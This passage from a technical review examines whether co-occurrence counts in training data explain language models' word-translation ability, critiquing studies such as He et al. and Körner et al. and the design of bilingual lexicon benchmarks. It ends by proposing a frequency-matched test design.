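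This might also explain why the counts are so uninformative for pairs without English. If the model translates French to Chinese through English, it matters little how often the French and Chinese words appear together. How often each word appears with its English equivalent should then predict the model's behaviour better, and researchers could check this with the same search tools.

#### Too little text in other languages

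A simpler explanation for the low values is that Dolma contains very little text in these languages. In a sample of OLMo's training data that He and colleagues used for a later experiment, 0.1% was French, 0.3% Chinese and 0.2% Japanese. If French and Japanese appeared independently, only about two documents in a million would contain both. The real number is probably higher, since some websites publish in several languages, but many word pairs may still have a count of zero.

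Zero counts pull an AUC towards 0.5. Suppose 70% of the items in each group had a count of zero. Both items would have positive counts in only 9% of comparisons, and the rest would be ties or cancel out. Even if the AUC among items with positive counts were 0.65, the overall AUC would be 0.51. The values for French, Chinese and Japanese therefore don't show that co-occurrence is unimportant for those pairs. Reporting the share of zero counts would make these values easier to interpret.

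#### Whether the model needs the third word

Even if the lens reads the layers correctly, the third word could be a by-product. The model may make "lung" more probable because it is processing a word about lungs, and produce the Chinese translation without using "lung".

Researchers can investigate this with activation patching, which overwrites part of a model's internal state, as in the experiment that produced "moulin". *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) combines patching with the logit lens to study translation. Gupta and colleagues used patching to check a logit lens result, which had suggested that a model answering a multiple-choice question first gathers the possible answers and then chooses among them. They took the state from a prompt that called for "positive" or "negative" and inserted it while the model was answering a question with options A to D. The model still answered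 with a letter when they patched early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. The change came at about the point the lens had suggested.

One could suppress the part of the model's state that corresponds to "lung" and see whether the model still finds the Chinese word for "bronchitis". Suppressing the part for an unrelated word would provide a comparison. He et al. report no such test.

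A later study by Körner and colleagues avoids some of these problems by following particular words through the layers. At each layer, they compared the probability of the correct translation with that of the source word, including all the tokens of longer words. They also followed the word for the same concept in all nine of their languages. In the finished model, the languages' probabilities separated only in the last third of the layers, as one would expect if the model settles on the meaning before the language. Körner and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may be badly calibrated in the middle layers and biased between scripts, but they support their conclusions by altering and swapping parts of the model. They didn't look for third words such as "lung" or cite He and colleagues, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the link between co-occurrence and the two patterns.

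### Searching the corpus for pivot words

If a model learns to go from "bronchitis" to "lung" and then to 支气管炎, its training text should link "lung" with both of the other words. He and colleagues searched for such links among items with pivot behaviour whose source word and translation shared no tokens. For each item, they used infini-gram to sample 2,000 documents containing the source word and another 2,000 containing the translation. They then measured how frequent every token was in each sample and subtracted its background frequency in the corpus. The smaller of the two results was the token's score:

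score = min(frequency with source word − background, frequency with translation − background)

Suppose "lung" appears in 30% of the documents with "bronchitis", 6% of those with 支气管炎 and 1% of all documents. The first two rates exceed the overall rate by 29 and 5 percentage points, and the score is the smaller number, 5. "The" might appear in 95%, 40% and 92% of the same groups, so its differences are 3 and −52 and its score is −52. Taking the smaller number excludes tokens linked to only one of the two words.

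Subtracting frequencies still favours common tokens. A token that rises from 20% to 30% in both samples scores 10 points, while one that rises from 0.01% to 4% scores about 4, even though it has become 400 times as frequent. PMI uses ratios, so it would rank the second token higher.

The team kept the 50 tokens with the highest scores for each item and used DeepSeek, another language model, to remove the meaningless ones. They then used the logit lens to measure the total probability of the remaining tokens in each of OLMo-7B's last eight layers. For English to Chinese, the total rose until the 28th layer and then fell. The team interprets this as the model moving first to the pivot words and then to the answer.

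The total never exceeded 20%, but the team points out that 50 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,253 would have an average total of only about 0.1%. This is a weak comparison because any set of words related to the topic should have a higher total than a random set, whether or not the model uses them as intermediate steps. A better comparison would use the pivot words found for a different item on a similar topic, such as "asthma" for "bronchitis". The total would also be expected to rise and fall if the model first narrowed down the topic and then settled on one word, leaving less probability for all the others.

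The low totals make the confidence explanation more plausible. An item belongs to the pivot group only if a third word reaches a higher probability than the answer. If the search found the right third words, and their total is usually below 20%, the answers to these items probably had low probabilities too. This evidence is only suggestive, because the words may peak in different layers for different items, which an average for each layer would hide. The search may also have missed the words that the lens identified, and the paper does not report how often the two agree.

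The search method also makes it harder to separate co-occurrence from meaning. It identifies pivot words by how often they appear with the source word and with the translation, so pivot behaviour may be a chain of two learned associations. A model that translates "bronchitis" by way of "lung" could fail if either association is weak, even if it has learned what bronchitis is.

### Training on documents with many pivot words

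He and colleagues also tested whether training on text with many pivot words improves translation. They took a late checkpoint of OLMo-1B, a smaller model, and trained three copies for another 1,000 steps on different data. The first copy continued with the original training data. The second had more French, Chinese and Japanese documents. The third had about the same amount of text in those languages as the second, but from documents with many pivot words.

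To choose these documents, the team counted which tokens appeared together in a sample of multilingual text. They discarded tokens that had no frequent partners, as well as the 10% with the most partners, which would include words such as "the". They treated the remaining tokens as possible pivots and selected the roughly 450,000 documents that ranked highest for them. This definition of a pivot is much looser than the one in the corpus search, because it doesn't require a token to connect any particular word with its translation.

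The score in the table is the team's distractor-adjusted probability of the correct translation, averaged over all 12 directions of translation.

| Training data | French | Chinese | Japanese | Documents with these languages | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 34,000 | 0.1420 |
| More multilingual text | 1.7% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 502,000 | 0.1506 |
| Selected for pivot words | 1.0% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 450,000 | 0.1552 |

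The selected documents raised the score by 0.013 over the original data. Unselected multilingual text produced about two-thirds of that gain, so the selection method added 0.005.

Half of this remaining gain came from French to English, where the score rose from 0.33 to 0.36. Japanese to English rose from 0.12 to 0.14. The scores for the other ten directions changed by no more than 0.01, and two of them fell. The French result gives the method some support, because the selected data contained less French than the unselected data. But the study reported only one score per direction for each set of training data and no estimate of random variation, so the remaining gain of 0.005 is weak evidence.

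The selected multilingual dataset also had more Chinese and less French and Japanese than the other, and the team chose its documents from a larger pool. Removing documents with few pivot words may have improved the general quality of the text by removing lists and boilerplate. It may also have favoured parallel text, which Shao and colleagues found to be much more useful for translation than other bilingual documents. A random selection from the same pool, with the same language mix and share of parallel text, would help separate these explanations.

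He and colleagues note that they could test the method only on OLMo-1B, because few developers publish their checkpoints, training data and code. They measured whether the extra training improved translation scores, but not whether it made the model more likely to use pivot words.

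## How much of translation success the counts explain

Unlike He and colleagues, Körner and colleagues compared co-occurrence counts with a model's progress at translation. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, they tried to predict when their model would first translate each word pair correctly, using the frequency of each word and the number of times the two appeared close together. These three counts explained 8.7% of the variance, with co-occurrence contributing about 3.2 percentage points. This suggests that a co-occurrence shortcut has little effect, although the study's design could have hidden a strong one.

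### A model with 200 checkpoints

The team trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on about 37 billion tokens of filtered web text. Half of the training sequences were in English, and the other half was split equally among French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The team saved a checkpoint every 500 training steps, or 185 million tokens, and could count how often any word had appeared in the training data up to each checkpoint.

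They did not deliberately add parallel text. To estimate how much the data contained anyway, they searched the data from 51 stretches of training for sentences in different languages with nearly the same meaning. The share of matching sentences ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish, and stayed roughly constant throughout training. Some of these matches may have come from separate documents, in which case they gave the model no direct training in linking the two sentences.

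The test covered 100 concepts in all 72 translation directions, or 7,200 word pairs. All the English words were among the 20,000 most common. The final model translated 32.1% of the pairs correctly, while EuroLLM, a model of similar size trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 61.1%. The count analysis therefore describes an early stage of learning, and counts may matter more or less in a fully trained model.

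### Dividing up the 8.7%

Explained variance measures how much the counts improve predictions of the step at which the model first gets a pair right. Without the counts, the best guess for every pair is the average across all pairs. Using the counts to make a separate guess for each pair reduces the sum of the squared errors by 8.7%. The typical error falls by only about half that percentage, for example from 20,000 steps to about 19,100.

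The three counts are correlated with one another (0.31 to 0.46), so Körner and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the explained variance among them. This method adds the counts to the analysis in every possible order and averages the variance each one contributes.

Suppose source frequency alone explained 6% of the variance, co-occurrence alone explained 5%, and the two together explained 8%. If source frequency were added first, it would account for 6 percentage points and co-occurrence would add 2. In the opposite order, co-occurrence would account for 5 points and source frequency would add 3. The averages would be 4.5 points for source frequency and 3.5 for co-occurrence. With three counts, the average is over six orders.

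| Count | Share of the explained variance | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Source word frequency | 45.1% | 3.9% |
| Co-occurrence | 37.3% | 3.2% |
| Translation frequency | 17.6% | 1.5% |
| All three | 100% | 8.7% |

The 3.2% for co-occurrence is 37.3% of 8.7%. It combines what co-occurrence explains alone with what it explains beyond the marginal frequencies. The part beyond the marginal frequencies is more relevant to a shortcut, because it separates the effect of seeing two words together from the effect of seeing each word often.

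Körner and colleagues don't report that quantity, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose each pair of counts had a correlation of 0.4, and all three counts were related to the time of learning in the same direction. Co-occurrence would then explain about 5.5% of the variance on its own, but would add only about 1.6 percentage points once the analysis included both marginal frequencies.

### Why a small percentage could hide a large effect

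#### The counts stop when the model succeeds

The analysis used the counts up to step 10,000 for a pair that the model first translated correctly at that step, but used six times as much text for a pair learned at step 60,000. The outcome therefore partly determines the counts that are supposed to predict it.

If a model learned every word pair after exactly 30 co-occurrences, co-occurrence would completely determine when it learned each pair.

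| Pair | Co-occurrences per 1,000 steps | Step of first success | Count at that step | Count after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10,000 | 30 | 300 |
| B | 1 | 30,000 | 30 | 100 |
| C | 0.5 | 60,000 | 30 | 50 |

The count at the step of first success is the same for every pair, so it explains none of the variance, but the count over the whole run ranks the pairs in exactly the right order.

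The error can also make the counts seem to explain more than they do. Suppose co-occurrence had no effect on learning, and three word pairs each appeared together once per 1,000 steps. If the model happened to translate them correctly for the first time at steps 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000, their counts at those steps would be 10, 30 and 60. The counts would then explain all the variance in learning time, even though they had no effect on it. The marginal frequencies have the same problem.

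The 8.7% could therefore be too low or too high. Counting over the same stretch of training for every pair would avoid this problem. Since the team drew its training text at random, counts from the whole run should be a good guide to how quickly each pair built up co-occurrences. Explained variance also doesn't show whether higher counts went with earlier or later learning, and the team doesn't report which it was.

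#### The analysis leaves out the pairs the model never learned

Körner and colleagues left out the 42.2% of test pairs (about 3,040) that the model never translated correctly, because these pairs have no step of first success. If co-occurrence matters, many of them probably had low counts, and leaving them out would make the effect look smaller.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, could keep these pairs by treating each as not yet learned after 37 billion tokens.

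Only 4.4% of the test pairs were left out because the model could copy them. Another 18.5% shared some tokens but were kept. The model learned these earlier than pairs with no shared tokens, and the three counts don't measure spelling, so some of the unexplained variance probably comes from token overlap.

#### A first success may not last

The model translated 57.8% of the pairs correctly at one or more checkpoints, but only 32.1% at the end. The final model therefore got at least 1,850 pairs wrong that it had previously translated correctly, or 44% of those it ever got right.

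Some first successes may have been lucky guesses. If a model had a 0.5% chance of guessing a word at each checkpoint, it would have a 63% chance of getting it right at least once in 200 checkpoints. The real figure would be lower, because a model's answers change little from one checkpoint to the next. Still, lucky guesses add noise to the learning times that the counts can't predict. Treating a pair as learned only after the model had translated it correctly at, say, ten checkpoints in a row would make the learning times more reliable.

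#### One figure covers 72 directions

The model was much better at translating into English than out of it. Co-occurrence counts, which are the same in both directions, can't explain this difference. The analysis also pools language pairs that include English with pairs such as Japanese and Indonesian, whose words had far less text in which to appear together. A separate result for each direction would show whether the counts predict which words the model learns to translate within a single language pair.

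The team's 150-character limit on the distance between the two words also excludes most translations that follow a full paragraph. Körner and colleagues conclude that simple frequency counts don't strongly predict when a model learns a word, and they leave further investigation to future work. Their conclusion is fair for the counts they used, but co-occurrence could still have a larger effect than those counts show.

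### How this compares with the AUC result

The similarity between the two studies' results is a coincidence. The highest AUC that He and colleagues found, 0.65, corresponds to about a tenth of the variance, which is close to the other study's 8.7%. But their figure is for co-occurrence alone, while the 8.7% is for three counts together. The studies also differ in almost every other respect.

| | He and colleagues | Körner and colleagues |
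|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Direct or pivot behaviour | Step of the first correct translation |
| Model | OLMo-7B | Their own 1.7-billion-parameter model |
| Training text | Dolma, which is mostly English | Half English, half eight other languages |
| Unit of text | Whole document | 150 characters |
| Period counted | Whole corpus | Training up to the first success |
| Marginal frequency | Not included | Included for both words |
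| Result | One AUC per direction | One percentage for all directions |

The results don't contradict each other, because co-occurrence could influence how a model processes a word without much affecting when it learns the translation. Neither study compares the counts with accuracy at a fixed checkpoint, which would be needed to judge whether co-occurrence inflates a benchmark score.

### Counts and correct words in the same model

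Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) come closer to that comparison in *Just Go Parallel*. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on up to 167 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. The text was 82% English, 0.19% Indonesian and 0.12% Chinese, and they added no parallel text.

They then took Chinese and Indonesian test sentences with English translations and used a program to match the words. They split these words into two groups: those that shared a 2,048-token stretch of training text with their translation at least once, and those that never did. A word counted as correctly translated if its English equivalent appeared in the model's output. They also grouped the words into 21 bands by the frequency of the Chinese or Indonesian word.

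Words that had appeared with their translations were translated correctly more often. The comparison by frequency band makes it less likely that source frequency alone produced the difference. But the study doesn't adjust for the frequency of the English word, which could also produce the difference. A common word such as "year" is more likely to appear in a document with its Chinese equivalent. It is also more likely to appear in the model's output, regardless of the source sentence.

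The model was also barely able to translate. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 1.30 BLEU from Chinese to English and 1.52 from Indonesian, so many of its correct words may have been accidental. Qorib and colleagues conclude that the amount of bilingual text significantly affects translation. Their comparison only separates words with some co-occurrence from words with none, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes as the count rises.

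#### The same sentences in a different order

A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that co-occurrence matters. Qorib and colleagues added translated sentences throughout the training text of two models. In one version, each sentence was next to its translation. In the other, they shuffled the English sentences, so that each Chinese or Indonesian sentence came before an unrelated English one. Each word was equally frequent in both versions, but words appeared near their translations far more often in the first.

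The table gives BLEU scores with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Direction | Next to the translation | Shuffled | No translated text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Indonesian | 31.80 | 3.31 | 2.60 |
| Indonesian to English | 33.66 | 13.90 | 0.97 |
| English to Chinese | 23.21 | 3.76 | 0.79 |
| Chinese to English | 12.51 | 2.69 | 0.83 |

The differences are large enough to be convincing, although the team trained each model only once. The first model also had far more practice translating, so the differences don't come from vocabulary alone. And because the model may have learned what words mean from the paired sentences, the differences don't show that it used a shortcut.

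The order of the two languages mattered too. When Qorib and colleagues ended a model's training with only English-to-Chinese translations, it scored 28.51 in that direction and 0.01 in reverse, with no examples in the prompt. Ending with Chinese-to-English translations gave 16.10 in that direction and 0.13 in reverse. An ordinary co-occurrence count would not capture this difference. The reverse scores probably overstate the gap in vocabulary, because these models often produced nonsense when asked to translate in reverse.

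#### Differences between languages

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang and colleagues compared translation scores with how often matching phrases in two languages appeared in the same documents. They tested Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, on six languages, listed here from fewest matching phrases to most: Hungarian, Czech, German, Italian, Spanish and French. Scores generally rose with the number of matching phrases for models above about 410 million parameters.

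The comparison across languages has only one data point per language, and French differs from Hungarian in more than phrase counts. The Pile probably contains more French than Hungarian, and French shares more vocabulary with English. The same study found no significant correlation for individual phrases, so the correlation across languages can be strong even if counts predict little about which phrases a model knows within each language.

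Wang and colleagues also estimated how much training on particular documents would help with a test item. Documents that contained both phrases helped more than documents that contained only the phrase in the answer. The gap was smaller for translation than for trivia or general-knowledge questions.

Marginal frequency can matter a great deal when the vocabulary is specialised. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examines translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. The rarity of terms in a separate corpus of Ancient Greek strongly predicted failed translations. The study didn't measure how often the Greek terms appeared with English equivalents, so it can't separate the effect of marginal frequency from that of co-occurrence. But it is a reason to expect counts to predict more when a test includes very rare words, which the test by Körner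 and colleagues did not.

### What facts can tell us about translations

Researchers have studied co-occurrence more closely for facts than for translations. Merullo and colleagues cite earlier findings that models recall facts better when the terms involved are more frequent. In their own work, the quality of linear formulas for relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, correlated more closely with co-occurrence (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (the country, 0.66) or the object (the city, 0.59).

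The formulas became reliable once the terms in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, and about 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

A correlation of 0.82 corresponds to 67% of the variance explained, far more than the 3.2% for translation. Much of the difference may come from averaging. Merullo and colleagues compared whole relations, and averaging over many facts removes chance differences between them. Körner and colleagues predicted each word pair separately.

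A model can also answer correctly when the formula for a relation works poorly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the formula for that relation worked in just 44% of cases. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, so a model can be accurate with low co-occurrence counts, even when its internal processing looks different from that for more common facts.

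A newer result weakens the case for co-occurrence. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports rank correlations for OLMo 3 7B of 0.46 for co-occurrence, 0.57 for object (answer) frequency and 0.14 for subject frequency. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they are rank correlations and the study used a different measure of how well the formulas work. Answer frequency alone was a slightly better guide than co-occurrence in this study, but it contributed least of the three counts in the word-translation study, so the ranking of the counts may not carry over from facts to translations.

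Co-occurrence probably matters less for translation than for factual recall. A model can hardly learn that Arcturus is in the constellation Boötes unless some text links the two names, but it may match "sky" with "Himmel" from separate English and German texts. Co-occurrence counts are also a better measure of how often a model sees a fact than of how often it sees a translation, because a document that names a country and its capital often states or implies the connection, while most bilingual documents contain no translation.

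### When early learning depends on co-occurrence

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, followed the effect of co-occurrence through training. They used transcripts of conversations with children to study how models link words to the things those words refer to. The transcripts contain speech and descriptions of the scene, such as a child taking a book.

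The team gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for speech and one for scene descriptions. A model therefore could not copy the answer and had to learn that "book" in a description corresponds to "book" in speech, much as it has to learn that "beef" corresponds to 牛肉.

For 100 common nouns, the team measured how much more probable the spoken word became when the description contained the matching object instead of a different one. At each checkpoint, they compared this gain with the log of the number of 512-token stretches of training text that contained both tokens. They repeated the training five times with different random starting points.

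In transformers, the type of model behind most current language models, co-occurrence explained more and more of the differences between words early in training. It then explained less, while the average gain kept rising. The same happened when images replaced the written descriptions. Wu, Ma and colleagues conclude that the models first relied on simple co-occurrence and later learned something more general.

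The decline could also occur while the model still uses the links it memorised. Once a model has been trained enough on every common noun, further co-occurrences may make little difference. The remaining differences in translation success would then come from other things, such as how well each noun fits the test sentences. Testing nouns that seldom appeared with their counterparts would help to separate these explanations.

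The experiment is also easier than translation in one respect. Speech and scene descriptions appear together throughout the transcripts, whereas most web pages are in one language. A model trained on web text might stay in the early stage for much longer with a pair such as French and Japanese, or learn the pair mainly from separate texts and skip that stage.

Comparing a model's accuracy at each checkpoint with the co-occurrence counts up to that point would work well for word translation. Researchers could do this with the checkpoints, test words and code that Körner and colleagues have released, using the same amount of training text for every pair and keeping the pairs the model gets wrong. If the model relied on co-occurrence early in training but less so later, the accuracy gap between high-count and low-count pairs with similar marginal frequencies should first widen and then narrow.

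## Choosing test words so that frequency does not decide the score

The same model can score differently depending on the choice of test words. Suppose a model correctly translates 90% of word pairs with high co-occurrence counts and 30% of pairs with low counts. If 80% of the test pairs have high counts, the model scores 78% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30). If only half do, it scores 60%.

The mix of high-count and low-count pairs can also determine which of two models scores higher. In this invented example, Model B is worse on high-count pairs but much better on low-count ones.

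| Share of high-count pairs in the test | Model A (90% high, 30% low) | Model B (75% high, 60% low) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 67.5% |
| 20% | 42% | 63% |

Each of these scores is correct, but only for vocabulary with the same mix, so readers need to know the mix to interpret the score. Model A's 60-point gap doesn't prove that it uses a co-occurrence shortcut, since word frequency alone could produce the gap.

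### How existing tests choose their words

He and colleagues translated English words from the Oxford Dictionary with Microsoft's translation tool. They then tested the language model DeepSeek on these words with multiple-choice questions and kept only the words for which its answer matched the translation. The resulting 2,000 words are 1,423 nouns, 404 adjectives and 173 verbs.

The filter was meant to remove ambiguous items, but it may also keep a larger share of the pairs whose words often appear together, because DeepSeek is a language model too. Suppose the original list had 1,500 high-count and 1,500 low-count pairs, and DeepSeek agreed with the translation for 95% of the first group and 60% of the second. The filtered list would have 1,425 high-count and 900 low-count pairs, and model A's score would rise from 60% to 67%. It could rise further, because the low-count pairs that pass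 the filter are probably easier for other models as well.

The effect may be much smaller. Recognising a translation among several options is easier than producing it, so DeepSeek may have passed nearly every item. The dataset still contains uncommon words such as "chicory" and "businesslike". The paper doesn't report how many items the filter removed. Comparing the co-occurrence counts of the kept and rejected items would show how large the effect is.

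#### Names and missing answers in MUSE

MUSE's 110 dictionaries were generated automatically and not corrected by hand. In *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) asked speakers of German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi to label the test words by word class. In the dictionaries that translate into English, an average of 24.9% of the test words were proper nouns, such as names of people and places.

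Scores on names depended heavily on the training text. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested a system that maps German word representations onto English ones, first with representations learned from the German and English Wikipedias, then with others learned from text collections that had less content in common.

| Word class | Accuracy with Wikipedia | Accuracy with less similar text |
|---|---|---|
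| Common nouns | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| Verbs | 57.9% | 55.5% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 66.4% | 59.4% |
| Proper nouns | 83.0% | 37.6% |

Co-occurrence between the languages is unlikely to have caused the drop, because this kind of system learns its word representations from each language separately. A more likely cause is that the two Wikipedias describe many of the same people and places. Names pose a further problem for language models, because many are spelled the same in both languages and the model can copy them.

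Removing the names and a few invalid pairs made the tests about a quarter smaller and changed the ranking of the systems. For English to Arabic, a system called RCSLS was behind another called VecMap on the original test but came first on the cleaned one.

Even the cleaned dictionaries lacked many valid answers. On English to Bulgarian, RCSLS led VecMap by 6.7 percentage points. RCSLS alone was scored correct on 125 words, and VecMap alone on 50. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues checked these words by hand and found that VecMap's answer was also valid for 73% of the 125, and RCSLS's for half of the 50. The dictionary often listed only a word's basic form. For "joke", it included the Bulgarian for "joke" but not for "the joke", which is also a single word. Counting all the valid answers removes most of RCSLS's lead. The paper puts the corrected lead at 0.1 percentage points, although its own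 figures give about 0.8.

#### Tests that favour common words

MUSE also contains few rare words. *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* (Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues, 2019) examined its 12 dictionaries between French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese and found that most of the words were among the 10,000 most frequent in their language. The dictionaries also included very few inflected forms. On average, they had only 3% of each verb's possible forms.

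To test rarer words, Czarnowska and colleagues built 40 dictionaries that include most forms of every word and reported accuracy separately for nine frequency bands. Accuracy from Catalan to Portuguese was 83% for the 10,000 most frequent words and 40% for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000. They also gave the number of words in each band, so readers can judge how reliable each result is.

These systems learned from each language separately, so they could not have learned the test pairs from seeing the words together. Their accuracy still dropped on rare words, in a way that looks like the effect of a co-occurrence shortcut. A language model's accuracy could therefore fall just as steeply on rare words without any shortcut.

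Grammatical form also affects accuracy. From French to Spanish, the best system translated 55.1% of singular nouns correctly but only 2.0% of plural commands. A test with more verbs among its low-count pairs than among its high-count pairs could therefore show an accuracy gap that has little to do with co-occurrence.

Czarnowska and colleagues found another problem in how MUSE divides its words between training and test lists. About 20% of the test words were forms of a word in the training list. For example, the test included the French "perdent" (they lose), while the training list included "perdre" (to lose). With a language model, the test word can similarly be a form of a word in the prompt's solved examples.

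#### XLING and PanLex-BLI

XLING, a benchmark for eight languages, leaves some of the easiest words out of its test set. According to Li and colleagues, its smaller training list contains the 1,000 most frequent words, and its 2,000 test pairs include less frequent ones. PanLex-BLI covers 15 languages with less available text and also has 2,000 test pairs for each direction.

Li and colleagues tested the language model LLaMA-13B on XLING and PanLex-BLI, choosing prompt examples from 1,000 training pairs. It averaged 57.9% on XLING and 40.7% on PanLex-BLI. ContrastiveBLI, a system based on word representations, scored 53.7% and 43.4%, so the ranking of the two systems reversed between benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in both languages and words, and these averages don't show how much each difference contributed to the reversal.

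The words in the solved examples can also affect the score. Li and colleagues chose five examples close in meaning to each test word. To translate the Croatian word for "sesame", for example, the model received five plant names with their translations. When the examples came from a set of 5,000 training pairs, this method raised LLaMA-13B's average on XLING to 60.2%, compared with 56.9% for random examples. The five plant names indicate the topic of the answer, so association by topic is more likely to succeed. A test for shortcuts should therefore use examples unrelated to the test word.

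#### ChiKhaPo

Chang and Bafna built ChiKhaPo from GATITOS and the Intercontinental Dictionary Series where they could, and otherwise from PanLex, a much larger collection. They left out languages with fewer than 100 entries.

They acknowledge that PanLex has many errors in some languages, and that the word lists don't distinguish senses and omit some valid synonyms. Some entries make odd test items, such as the French "un des quadruplés" (one of the quadruplets). Each language also has its own list. A list with a few hundred entries may contain mostly basic vocabulary, while one with thousands probably includes more specialised words. A difference in scores between two languages could therefore come from the lists as well as the model.

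### Balancing by English frequency

Körner and colleagues built their test from ChiKhaPo but controlled the selection more closely. They randomly chose 125 concepts (40 nouns, 40 verbs, 25 adjectives and 20 adverbs), balanced by the frequency of the English word. They used 25 concepts for the solved examples and tested the other 100 in all 72 directions.

The word classes are approximate, because 43 of the 125 English words belong to more than one. "Dance", for example, can also be a verb, but it counts only as a noun in the balance of word classes.

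For each pair of languages, the team collected possible translations from five machine translation systems, several dictionaries and DeepL. They kept only candidates that at least one of the five systems had produced. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removed candidates with the wrong meaning, word class or number, and the team checked the rest by hand. For the French "matériaux", for example, the answer key accepts "materials" but not "material".

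This method also relies on other models, but more safely than the DeepSeek filter. When the models miss a rare translation, the test loses an accepted answer, whereas the DeepSeek filter removes the whole item. Körner and colleagues expect most remaining errors to be missing answers, which would make scores slightly too low, especially in languages with shorter lists.

Balancing test words by English frequency doesn't balance co-occurrence, because two English words can be equally common while one appears beside its translation far more often. "Charger" might be in thousands of multilingual product listings, while "awkward" appears mostly in English conversations. The translations can also differ in frequency, even when the English words don't. The same 100 concepts are also used for directions such as Japanese to Indonesian, where the frequency of the English word is only a rough guide to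 that of either word in the pair.

The test is also small for studying co-occurrence within one direction. Splitting 100 concepts into two equal groups leaves 50 in each. If the model gets about half of them right, the standard error of each group's accuracy is 7 percentage points, so only a very large gap between the groups would be distinguishable from chance.

### Separating copying from co-occurrence

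In the test by Körner and colleagues, 4.4% of the pairs allow an exact copy of the source word, 18.5% share some tokens and 77.1% share none. The model got roughly 90% of the exact copies right. These pairs contribute about 4 percentage points to its overall score of 32.1%, and without them it would score about 29%.

Token overlap depends on the languages. Chinese and Japanese words never share tokens with words in the Latin alphabet, while Spanish and Portuguese have many identical words. Copying also causes more errors between similar languages. At the end of training, about half of the model's wrong answers between Spanish and Portuguese were copies of the source word. Partial overlap can also mislead the model. When asked for the French equivalent of the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), it answered "irréparable" instead of "erroné".

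Körner and colleagues also weakened the model's copying by halving some of the numbers that promote copying in its first three layers. In the finished model, exact copies fell from 2,203 to 964, while translation accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points, mostly on words where copying gives a correct answer. This is good evidence that copying accounts for only a small part of the score, at least in this model and test.

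Copying the source word can still look like an effect of co-occurrence. International words such as "algorithm" often have similar forms in several languages and may also appear in many bilingual documents. Suppose a model gets 90% of identically spelled pairs and 50% of all others right, regardless of co-occurrence. If 30% of the high-count pairs and 10% of the low-count pairs are identically spelled, the model scores 62% on the high-count group and 54% on the low-count group, an 8-point gap due entirely to spelling.

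Models can use partial overlap between the two words in a pair, so leaving out only pairs of identical words isn't enough. It is safest to compare models on pairs with no shared tokens and report results for the other pairs separately. Models split words into tokens differently, so researchers need to check the overlap again for each model.

### Building a matched test

A better test would compare pairs whose words are equally common but appear together more often in some pairs than in others.

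1. Start with a list several times longer than the final test. In the model's own training corpus, count how often each source word and each translation appears, and how often the two appear together.
2. Match translation pairs with similar marginal frequencies. The two source words should be about equally frequent, for example within 20% of each other, and so should the two translations. Match them on word class and grammatical form as well.
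3. Keep only matches in which one pair's co-occurrence count is at least ten times the other's. Put the pair with the higher count in the high group and the other in the low group.
4. Remove pairs that share tokens, or put them in a separate test.
5. Ask bilingual speakers to correct the translations and add missing ones, without telling them which group each pair belongs to. If they reject a pair, replace it with another that fits the match.
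6. Report the accuracy and number of items for each group, in each translation direction.

Two invented matches show how the groups work.

| Match | Group | Source word frequency | Translation frequency | Co-occurrence count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 500,000 | 20,000 | 900 |
| 1 | Low | 480,000 | 21,000 | 40 |
| 2 | High | 60,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 2 | Low | 63,000 | 2,800 | 2 |

The high pair in the second match has a lower co-occurrence count than the low pair in the first, because its words are much rarer. A single cut-off for the whole test would put more pairs of common words in the high group, and frequency would again affect the comparison. Within a match, raw counts and PMI nearly always agree on which pair is higher, because both pairs have almost the same expected count.

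Matching also makes the results easier to analyse. Suppose a test has 400 matches. The model gets both pairs right in 200 of them, only the high pair in 90, only the low pair in 50 and neither in 60. Its accuracy is 72.5% on the high group and 62.5% on the low group. The 10-point difference comes entirely from the 140 matches with one right answer, and its 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 16 percentage points. This gap would be much better evidence of a shortcut than the same gap in an unmatched test, although the model might also have learned the meanings of the high group's words better from the bilingual text.

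Languages with plenty of text should have enough word pairs that match in frequency but differ in co-occurrence count. In Körner and colleagues' training data, the correlations between the marginal frequencies and the co-occurrence count were at most 0.46, so word pairs with similar frequencies can have quite different co-occurrence counts. Two languages that are both scarce in the corpus may not have enough pairs for the high co-occurrence group.

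### Costs and remaining errors

Matching makes errors in the answer key more important. When two common words rarely appear together, the listed translation may not be the usual one, so the low group will tend to contain more bad translations. Suppose a model knows 70% of the words in each group, but the key is wrong for 5% of the high group and 20% of the low group. If the model never gives the key's wrong answers, it scores 66.5% on the high group and 56% on the low group. The key alone causes this 10.5-point gap, so checking by hand matters most for low-count pairs.

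Some pairs in the low group will have a count of zero only because the search missed them. A second search with another tool would catch some of these, and pairs that still have a count of zero are better reported as a separate group.

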